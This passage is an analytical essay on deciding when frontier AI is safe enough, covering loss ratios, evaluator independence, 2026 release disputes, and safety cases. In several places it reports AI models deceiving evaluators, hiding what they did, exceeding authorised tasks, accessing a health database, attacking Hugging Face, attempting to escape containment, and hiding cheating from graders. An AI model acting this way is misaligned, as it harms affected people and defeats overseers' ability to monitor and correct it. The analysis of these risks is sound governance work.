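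A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with ones it cannot answer yet. This is a useful correction. Cheaper computing may let developers measure harm rates that are too low to measure today, but it won't establish how bad a pandemic is compared with going without a cure.

Weinberg thought that a scientist's most important job in these debates was to make clear where science ends. He complained that in a bitter argument about low-level radiation, neither side would say that the question was unresolvable. An evaluator who calls a model "safe" because of its harm rate makes a similar mistake by presenting a value judgment as a finding.

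### How values enter the calculation

Kaur shows where such a judgment enters the calculation after a clean result. Let *L*, the loss ratio, be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. A clean result multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, Λ.

After the test, releasing the model is the better choice if

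P(unsafe) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of needless delay shows that *L* times the new odds must be at most 1. The new odds are *O* × Λ, so the developer should release only if

Λ ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*)

The right-hand side is τ, the threshold for good enough evidence in the earlier formulas. It combines a belief about the model with a judgment about how bad the possible outcomes would be.

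Suppose a model has passed 520 prompts without a harmful answer, and its harm rate is either 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. Ann and Ben both started with even odds, so by the earlier calculation they now agree there is about a 7% chance that the model has the higher rate. Ann thinks an unsafe release would be twice as bad as a needless delay, so she needed only 138 clean prompts and is satisfied. Ben thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so he needs 915 and wants to keep testing.

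Two more people, Carla and Dev, have different beliefs about the model.

| | Loss ratio *L* | Odds of the 1% rate before the test | Clean prompts needed | Satisfied by 520? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 to 1 | 138 | Yes |
| Ben | 100 | 1 to 1 | 915 | No |
| Carla | 2 | 50 to 1 | 915 | No |
| Dev | 100 | 1 to 10 | 458 | Yes |

Ben and Carla ask for the same number of prompts for different reasons. Carla has the same loss ratio as Ann, but she was 98% sure that the model had the higher rate, perhaps because its predecessor did. If the developer showed her that it had fixed the predecessor's fault, she might lower her odds and accept the 520 prompts. Ben's loss ratio doesn't depend on evidence about the model. Evidence could still satisfy him by lowering his odds toward those of Dev, who shares his values but trusts the model more.

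People who disagree about a release would therefore benefit from stating *L* and *O* separately. Otherwise they may argue about the model when they disagree about costs, or accuse each other of recklessness when they only hold different beliefs about the model.

More testing can sometimes bring people with different values to the same decision. Ben wants only 777 more prompts than Ann, so a little more testing can end their disagreement. For much rarer harms, however, even Ann may need more trials than a developer can run.

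All four people have also assumed that a harm rate of 0.5% is acceptable. Someone who thinks that rate is too high would want a lower target before counting any prompts.

### Whose costs count

The loss ratio depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an unsafe release would do $10 billion of damage, and the company would have to pay $100 million of that. A needless delay would cost the company $50 million and its customers another $50 million. If the company counts only its own money, its loss ratio is 2, but the ratio for everyone together is 100. The company and a regulator could therefore disagree, as Ann and Ben do, even if both calculate correctly. Making the company pay for more of the damage would bring their ratios closer together.

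People who choose not to use a chatbot still bear the risk that it helps someone start a pandemic. Everyone has to live with the same level of that risk, whatever level they would have chosen. Someone who expects no benefit from the model loses nothing if its release is delayed, so they have good reason to demand more testing.

But people who never use a model may also gain from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, people who had no say in a delay could also die because of it.

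Developers face a more ordinary trade-off when they decide what a model should refuse. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions about medicines each week, and 1,000 of them come from people who want to poison someone. A strict setting blocks 990 of those 1,000 but refuses 5% of legitimate questions, while a looser one blocks 900 and refuses 0.1%. The strict setting prevents 90 more harmful answers a week and refuses about 49,000 more legitimate questions, or roughly 540 for each additional harmful answer prevented.

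Evaluators can measure both error rates, but not how many worried parents and nurses a developer should turn away to stop one poisoner, just as the freeway planners couldn't measure *w*. A developer that chooses either setting has put a value on this tradeoff, whether or not it says so.

Choosing between open and restricted release means trading some benefits for others. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can study it without permission, and a few companies no longer control who may use it. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. A university researcher and a hospital's head of security could agree on all of this and still want different policies.

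They may also disagree about what to compare the model with. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers now judge "marginal risk", which is how much risk a model adds relative to a baseline. The baseline might be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. By that standard, publishing a model adds little risk if a similar one is already public. But if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the total rises to 2.6 times its original level. European transport regulation also uses comparisons, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so small increases in risk cannot build up.

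### Who chooses the evaluators

A developer that pays for a test and controls access to it can influence the result without being dishonest, because whoever decides the length of the test largely decides whose values it reflects. A developer with Ann's loss ratio may sincerely believe that 138 clean prompts are enough. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 25% chance of passing a test of that length, but only about a 0.01% chance of passing the 915-prompt test that Ben wants.

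Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic's risk reports and model documents run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Kaur thinks independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better methods cannot remove. She wants independent evaluators to judge a test's design as well as its result, including whether the test is large enough and covers the right uses to support the claim the developer wants to make. She also recommends that independent bodies keep sets of unpublished prompts.

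Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company. They would have permanent access like an employee's, so that they could report incidents and check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its own safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would make it much harder for a company to omit bad news. But good access doesn't make an evaluator independent if the company can end the contract or is also a valuable client, as Anthropic is for another part of Accenture.

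Similar complaints arose over American nuclear power. Weinberg describes how the Atomic Energy Commission's staff scrutinised every reactor application before a public hearing. Harold Green, a law professor, argued that the public's representatives at these hearings knew less than the applicant's, and that the staff sided with the applicant. Weinberg replied that many applicants found the staff painfully slow and thorough. Even if Green was right, the applicant could not choose or dismiss the staff.

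### The disputes of 2026

Companies set most of their own thresholds for frontier AI. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) objected in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that such numbers had no rigorous justification. She asked why the threshold should be 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, and who had the authority to set it. She also warned that a company could argue for a higher figure to place its own model at a lower risk level.

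Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in the version of its scaling policy that took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company deciding whether to pause can legitimately consider a rival's progress. If another company will release an equally dangerous model next month, a pause prevents only one month of harm. But the rival can reason the same way, and then neither company pauses, even if each would gladly have paused if the other had agreed to.

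On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because, by its own standard, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

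"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

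The decision is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release, even a day before its developer conference, but much weaker evidence that the standard was set at the right level. Rai notes that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system's database. The people who depend on that system had no say in how OpenAI should weigh a model's persistence against unauthorised actions.

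The debate over how fast to develop AI involves the same kind of trade-off for the whole industry. Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express, he warned that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask for a halt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

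President Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The article also reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Trump's remark is about the harm of delay, not about how dangerous the models are. If slowing down means losing a contest that decides everything, the loss ratio falls and much weaker evidence of safety is enough. Amodei also considers the harm of delay. He says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He and Trump therefore disagree partly about whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead, which is a question of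 fact. If China agreed to a slowdown on Amodei's terms, it would be accepting a delay designed to keep it behind.

Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the choices of developers and governments change the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though never zero. thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the standard Anthropic wants others to match is "still woefully inadequate".

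A "very small" risk could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. When two writers disagree about whether a system is safe enough, but don't both give a figure, it is hard to tell how much they disagree about the danger itself and how much about what level of danger people should tolerate.

### How other industries agreed on limits

Societies often settle such questions without everyone sharing the same values, for example by setting numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. People still argue about what is practicable, but arguing about particular improvements to a plant is easier than arguing about nuclear power as a whole.

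Another way is to agree on a procedure. When Weinberg was writing, nobody could build a reactor in the United States until a licensing board had found "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe. Opponents could state their case at the board's hearing and cross-examine the other side. Weinberg thought this procedure suited trans-scientific questions of fact, such as whether all of a reactor's safety rods could fail at once. He wanted scientists to settle the questions research could answer, and politicians to decide those on which people's values differed.

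Drug regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, they began to require trials that were planned in advance and large enough to detect the harm in question. Kaur uses this history to argue that AI developers should adopt similar rules before a disaster forces them to.

Agreement was easier in these industries partly because people could count deaths per plant-year or side effects per thousand patients, and they mostly agreed that fewer was better. AI developers usually set thresholds for capabilities rather than for harms. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capabilities are a proxy for risk, and a poor one for harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which a model's test performance may not reveal. Fraud, discrimination and a pandemic are also hard to measure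 on one scale.

Drug regulators can refuse to approve a drug, whatever the manufacturer thinks of the evidence. Their task is also easier because the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit, and can refuse the drug. People who live near a nuclear plant cannot refuse the risk in the same way, which may be one reason nuclear power has remained more controversial than most medicines.

Better technology can also make a conflict smaller. American rules originally allowed a nuclear plant to expose groups of people nearby to an average of 170 millirems a year, and experts fought over whether this was safe. Then engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth as much or less, and regulators began lowering the limit to match. Experts had not settled whether the original limit was safe, but the answer now mattered much less. Similarly, a chatbot that was better at telling poisoners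 from nurses would give fewer harmful answers and refuse fewer legitimate questions, so it would matter less how many such refusals people would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

All of this took time, and AI policymakers may not have much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

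Even in nuclear power, agreement on what is safe enough has been local and incomplete. For years, Soviet engineers built pressurised water reactors without containment shells because they thought the accident a shell guards against was not credible, while American engineers added one safety system after another. Weinberg thought the American emphasis on safety was an advantage and credited it partly to public debate. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France, with access to the same science, kept its own running.

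A numerical limit also helps only if someone can show that a system meets it. Weinberg distrusted calculations that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about 1 in 10 million a year, because nobody could prove that engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail, and nobody could run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check. If governments set a limit like Britain's for frontier AI, people would argue instead about whether anyone could estimate a model's risk that precisely.

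People who cannot agree on numbers may still find an option they can all accept. Climate planners use a method called robust decision making to test each option against many plausible futures. Ziosi and colleagues say that nobody has established how well such methods suit frontier AI. Kasirzadeh recommends releasing powerful systems in stages, beginning in tightly controlled settings, and Ann and Ben might both agree to that. A release to 1,000 vetted users would give Ann some of the benefits now and limit the damage Ben fears. Ben would still worry about a model that could help a single user start a pandemic, or one that might escape from the controlled setting.

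## Is frontier AI safety a complicated or a complex problem?

People classify AI safety differently partly because they use the phrase for different things. It can mean getting a chatbot to refuse to write scam letters, which is a fairly well-defined task, or getting society through the arrival of very capable AI without serious harm, which is more like planning a freeway or raising a child.

### Reasons to call it wicked

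Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, writes in his online textbook, the AI Safety Book, that AI safety is a wicked problem rather than a mathematical puzzle with a permanent solution. He says it will probably need continuing, coordinated effort and strategies that people can adapt as circumstances change.

In an AI Safety Book exercise, Hendrycks distinguishes puzzles, problems and wicked problems. A school timetable is a puzzle, because whoever draws it up has all the information at the start. A fridge that no longer cools is a problem, because a mechanic understands how fridges work but still has to find the fault. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem. When one university banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their reusable bottles bought more sugary bottled drinks.

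Another of his examples is a tax on bachelors in Argentina around 1900, meant to encourage marriage. It exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down, so bachelors paid women to say they had. Officials could count the refusals accurately and still not know how many men were trying to marry. Evaluators face the same problem with a model that learns to pass a test, or fraudsters who learn what a filter blocks.

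This is a good reason to call AI safety complex, but it doesn't show that people disagree about the goal. The exemption would have encouraged cheating even if every Argentine had wanted more marriages.

In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) applies all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties of wicked problems to the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or surpass people across many kinds of work. One property is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and Doker points out that experts do not agree on what general intelligence is. People who treat AGI as an engineering problem will look to better computation, while those who treat it as an ethical problem will try to align its behaviour with human values. Doker concludes that fixed rules will not work and that, before AGI exists, regulators should adopt rules they can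 keep revising.

The argument from definitions is fairly weak, because regulators often do not need a definition of intelligence. They could write a rule for any model that finds unpublished software flaws, whatever people call it. Irreversibility, also on Doker's list, is a stronger reason, since a developer cannot take back a model it has published.

LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues argue in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that the difficulty lies in the society that uses AI. They describe that society as a complex adaptive system, in which many different actors respond to one another and the result differs from the sum of the parts. For example, when an algorithm promotes a political post, it does little harm to any one reader, and the damage becomes visible only across a whole society.

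The Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, held a workshop with scientists from Google DeepMind on measuring AI, and most frontier companies sent representatives. One speaker, the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad, stressed the need to measure feedback loops between people and AI. For example, a system that recommends videos learns from viewing habits that its earlier recommendations helped form. Testing the system by itself would not reveal this loop.

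### Reasons to treat it as engineering

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) give the most direct reply in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They review ten problems that AI2050, a philanthropic programme, wants researchers to solve by 2050, and claim that realistic and precise versions of them are not wicked. They separate questions of fact from questions of value, and argue that a mostly factual problem should have a near-optimal solution once people agree on a loss function, a rule that combines several measurements into one score.

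This argument depends mostly on people agreeing on the loss function. In the freeway example, the loss function is the formula with *w* in it, and Rittel and Webber thought that drawing up such a formula was the wicked part. The argument also leaves out changing conditions. Even if everyone agreed on how to score a fraud filter, this year's best filter might not be the best after fraudsters had studied it.

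Leech and colleagues also concede that problems directly involving human values are "better candidates" for wickedness, such as aligning AI systems' goals with human goals, deploying AI responsibly and governing it well. These make up much of what Hendrycks means by AI safety, so the two sides are closer than their opening claims suggest. Leech and colleagues add that rejecting the label "wicked" keeps open the possibility of solving the problems, which may be a good reason to keep trying but isn't evidence about what kind of problems they are.

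In practice, some people at OpenAI treat safety as an engineering problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company had begun to use internally. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the solution to such problems was careful measurement and monitoring, rather than alarmism or complacency.

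In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi replied that a company that keeps patching the latest issue is "sitting on a time bomb". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the same blogger, traces the disagreement to an assumption that AI will remain a "mere tool". If it does, safety largely means checking that it does what people intend, which engineers know how to approach. If AI systems instead come to act as independent agents, they will be more like the firms and states in Andersson and Törnberg's wicked systems.

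The OpenAI episode supports Ball's view that measurement and monitoring can find new failures, but it also shows that the tests before deployment were not enough. Ball and thezvi disagree about whether the next failures will be as easy to notice and undo.

### Four cases

"AI safety" is too broad to classify in one go, so the table applies the three criteria to four parts of it.

| Case | Agreed measure | Stable conditions | Shared verdict |
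|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a known class of harmful request | Largely: experts can recognise a usable answer | Partly: until the model, its tools or the attacks change | Largely: the main dispute is over legitimate users |
| Limiting help with cyberattacks | Partly: a break-in is easy to score, but overall harm is not | No: attackers, defenders and models all change | No: limits also fall on people defending their systems |
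| Ruling out harmful aims in a highly capable agent | No: people want the same result but cannot measure it well | No: more power, or no sign of a test, may change behaviour | Partly: people disagree about how much doubt to accept |
| Effects on jobs and institutions | No: gains and losses have no common scale | No: people and firms reorganise in response | No: some people gain while others lose |

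Some requests are of a known kind, such as those for a message that tricks someone into giving up a bank password. Two experts who read a model's reply will usually agree on whether a thief could use it. If the developer keeps the model fixed, testing it on a few thousand varied prompts can support a useful bound on its harm rate, though the bound may stop holding once attackers find a new approach. Most people want the model to refuse these requests. The main exceptions are security teams, who send their own colleagues fake scam messages as training.

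Narrowing the model's use would make this case almost entirely complicated rather than complex. If a bank's chatbot only answers questions about accounts, nobody needs it to write such messages, so it can refuse to write them with almost no loss of usefulness. Publishing the model's weights would make the case more complex, because anyone could then retrain the model.

Evaluators can easily see whether a model has broken into a test network, but the aim is to reduce harm overall. A limit on models that prevented some cyberattacks could do more harm than good if it also slowed the repair of software flaws, and a test on one model cannot show which effect is larger.

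Conditions changed quickly in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and extended a strict monitoring rule to all Astra activity involving tools. Many Astra tasks had to wait until engineers upgraded their environments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company admitted its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting them. A good result for an earlier model under the old rules would have done little to help OpenAI decide how to handle Astra.

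People also disagree about who should bear the burden of limits. A small software firm that loses access to the best tool for finding flaws in its own software may reasonably object to a limit that protects everyone else.

Common standards could improve the measure. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Restricting how models are used would probably help more. If a developer gave its most powerful hacking tools only to approved defenders working on their own systems, evaluators could test whether the model stayed within those systems. They would also have to test whether criminals could get approved.

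Nearly everyone wants a highly capable agent to have no harmful aims, but evaluators mostly see its behaviour, and evidence from inside models is not yet reliable enough to replace behavioural evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests how hard such aims are to measure. The framework tracked a capability only if its risk met five conditions, including that it was measurable. It put deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards on a separate list for further research.

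Even a good measure of a system's aims would not be enough to establish its safety. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on their proposals. For example, an agent with no harmful aims might reorganise a power grid in a way that its operators could no longer follow or reverse.

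Developers can make this case more tractable by asking whether the agent could escape a closed environment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the break-out attempts OpenAI's agents made during the autumn pause are now a continuous test. This measure is much better because everyone can recognise a successful escape. As in other control evaluations, though, a failed attempt is reassuring only if the attackers were at least as capable as the agent.

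**Jobs and institutions.** Economists can count jobs, but people disagree about how to weigh cheaper services against lost careers. A small trial can also measure jobs accurately and still mislead about what would happen if every firm adopted the system. Suppose one of ten equally sized accounting firms adopts an AI system that lets it serve each client with 20% fewer staff. Its lower prices attract 50% more clients, so it employs 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many people as before. If all ten firms adopt the system and the total number of clients stays the same, each firm ends up with 20% fewer staff than it started with.

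Even if the forecast were accurate, the clients and the accountants who lost their jobs would still disagree about whether the change was good. People can still agree on narrower questions. A town council might decide that an AI system for benefit claims succeeds if it halves the waiting time without wrongly rejecting more people. A trial in one office could settle whether the system succeeds there, but not what should happen to the office's clerks.

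### Do the solved parts add up?

Based on the table, frontier AI safety is a complex problem with complicated parts. That description fits many problems, so it is informative only if we also know how much of the danger lies in the complicated parts. Of the four cases, the best candidate for a complicated problem is the one involving requests that people already know about. This case still matters, because a known request can be for a pathogen recipe. But much of the disagreement about catastrophe concerns capable attackers and agents with aims of their own, and those cases do badly on most of the criteria.

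Solving each part of the problem would not automatically solve the whole. Suppose a developer has listed 20 ways a system could do serious harm and is 99% sure that it has prevented each one. Its confidence that it has prevented all 20 could be as low as 80%, depending on how the possible failures are related. Neither figure covers harms missing from the list.

Solving one part of the problem by itself can also make another part worse. If an automated grader saw a model's written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating, training might teach the model to leave the signs out, and the developer could lose one of its best ways of monitoring the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders.

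The choice of parts matters too. OpenAI's five conditions are a sensible way to decide which risks to prepare for first, but a risk isn't smaller just because nobody can measure it yet. A developer that tracked only measurable risks could deal with all of them and still miss the greatest danger.

Hendrycks argues that safe small systems do not guarantee a safe large one, because new behaviour can appear as systems grow. But he thinks scaling up a system that works is more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch. Researchers disagree about how often this new behaviour appears, and LaForge and colleagues note that some doubt whether language models have shown sudden new abilities at all.

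The best argument for assessing a system's safety by testing its parts is that one barrier can block many kinds of harm. A model with no connection to the outside world cannot attack a hospital or copy itself to another company's computers, even if nobody thought to list those dangers. Engineers can therefore learn a lot about the safety of the whole system by testing that barrier thoroughly. This works best during training and much less well after release, when the model has to send answers to outside users.

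### A certificate or a revisable permission

If a problem is complicated, a regulator or buyer can reasonably rely on a certificate. The manufacturer passes an agreed test, and the result remains valid until someone changes the product. A certificate would suit the bank's chatbot if the bank kept its model and tools fixed. Full monthly reviews would then add cost, and nobody would learn much from them.

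For a complex problem, a revisable permission makes more sense. It would name the model version, its tools and its permitted users, and specify what the developer must monitor and which events would suspend the permission. The user limits matter as much as the test results because they keep actual use closer to what the evaluators examined.

OpenAI's monitoring rule from August shows how a suspension might work. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour, which is far too long for some failures. OpenAI later recommended alerts that pause a training run automatically. Help Net Security reports that the August monitoring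 added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

Altman and Brockman have proposed something similar for the whole industry. Shared standards would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and people could adjust the limits as they became more confident in safety techniques. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing a threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

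The proposal needs a common measure of ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that gives the word that comes next an average probability of one in ten (using a geometric average) has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from reasoning in steps. InfoCom reports that outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's own figures. Companies might therefore agree on a measure that failed to show when a model had become dangerous.

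Standards can bring agreement about evidence without settling what people should accept. OpenAI seems to recognise this. It wants standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", but says the decision whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must also depend on informed democratic choices (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). The limits proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

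Revising a permission only helps if the system it covers can still be changed or withdrawn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European rules, commits the company to updating its approach as its processes and the law change. Such updates are useful while OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, but they could not withdraw a model whose weights were already public.

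### How a safety case combines evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites use them to decide whether to grant a licence. Safety cases became common after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

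Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain how an AI developer might write a safety case. It needs an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states where they apply. A reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The developer must also explain why following its own safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it follows the policy.

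Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The argument has several steps:

1. The objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year.
2. The developer identifies ways in which the system could cause such an event, and experts decide which abilities it would need.
3. Evaluations and outside red teams provide evidence that the model lacks those abilities.
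4. A forecast allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and for some further training.
5. If the model improves by more than that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Tests are used mainly in the third step. They could never establish the objective directly, because by the rule of three that would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The expert judgments link an ability to a number of deaths, and the forecast extends the test result beyond the day of the test. If an evaluator finds an ability that the experts considered necessary for a catastrophe, everyone can see which step has failed and what depended on it.

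Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient. It relies on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe, which developers can no longer claim for some dangers. For those dangers, developers would have to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance of this kind for much more dangerous systems.

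OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of ability.

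The guidelines described by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* combine evidence about the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would measure how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which this recognition would block further progress. They would use partly trained versions of the model to attack its closed environment, and would store records of its actions where neither staff nor agents could alter them. The guidelines call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

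These guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and product controls after release. A safety case for training cannot simply carry over to release, because strong isolation of the training environment does little to show that the public version is safe.

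### Objections to safety cases

A safety case can give false assurance if nobody can review it well, a criticism that Buhl and colleagues report from other industries. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent".

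Doubt about the argument itself can easily outweigh the risk it calculates. Let *d* be the chance that some essential assumption is false, *r₁* the yearly risk if the argument is sound, and *r₂* the yearly risk if it isn't. The overall risk is

(1 − *d*)*r₁* + *dr₂*

Suppose a developer argues that the risk is 1 in 10 million, which is the target, but there is a 1% chance that the argument rests on a false assumption, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the target. Even if there were no risk when the assumption was true, the developer would have to reduce the chance that it is false to 1 in 10,000 to meet the target. More evaluations would help only if they tested that assumption.

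thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but that even then they would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that listing the remaining risks may leave out the ones that matter. thezvi also wants developers to count an attempted violation as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, since a blocked attempt is good evidence about the barrier but bad evidence about the model, and the safety case depends on both.

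Developers would write their own safety cases, and they have an interest in the conclusion. Fixed rules reduce this problem because outsiders can check compliance more easily. Buhl and colleagues do not think either approach is always better, but they favour safety cases where experts are unsure which precise actions reduce the risk, and where rules would soon be out of date. By that reasoning, a regulator could set fixed rules for known classes of harmful request and require a safety case for a highly capable agent. Reviewing the agent's case would take more judgment, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this might also leave more room for undue favours to the developer.
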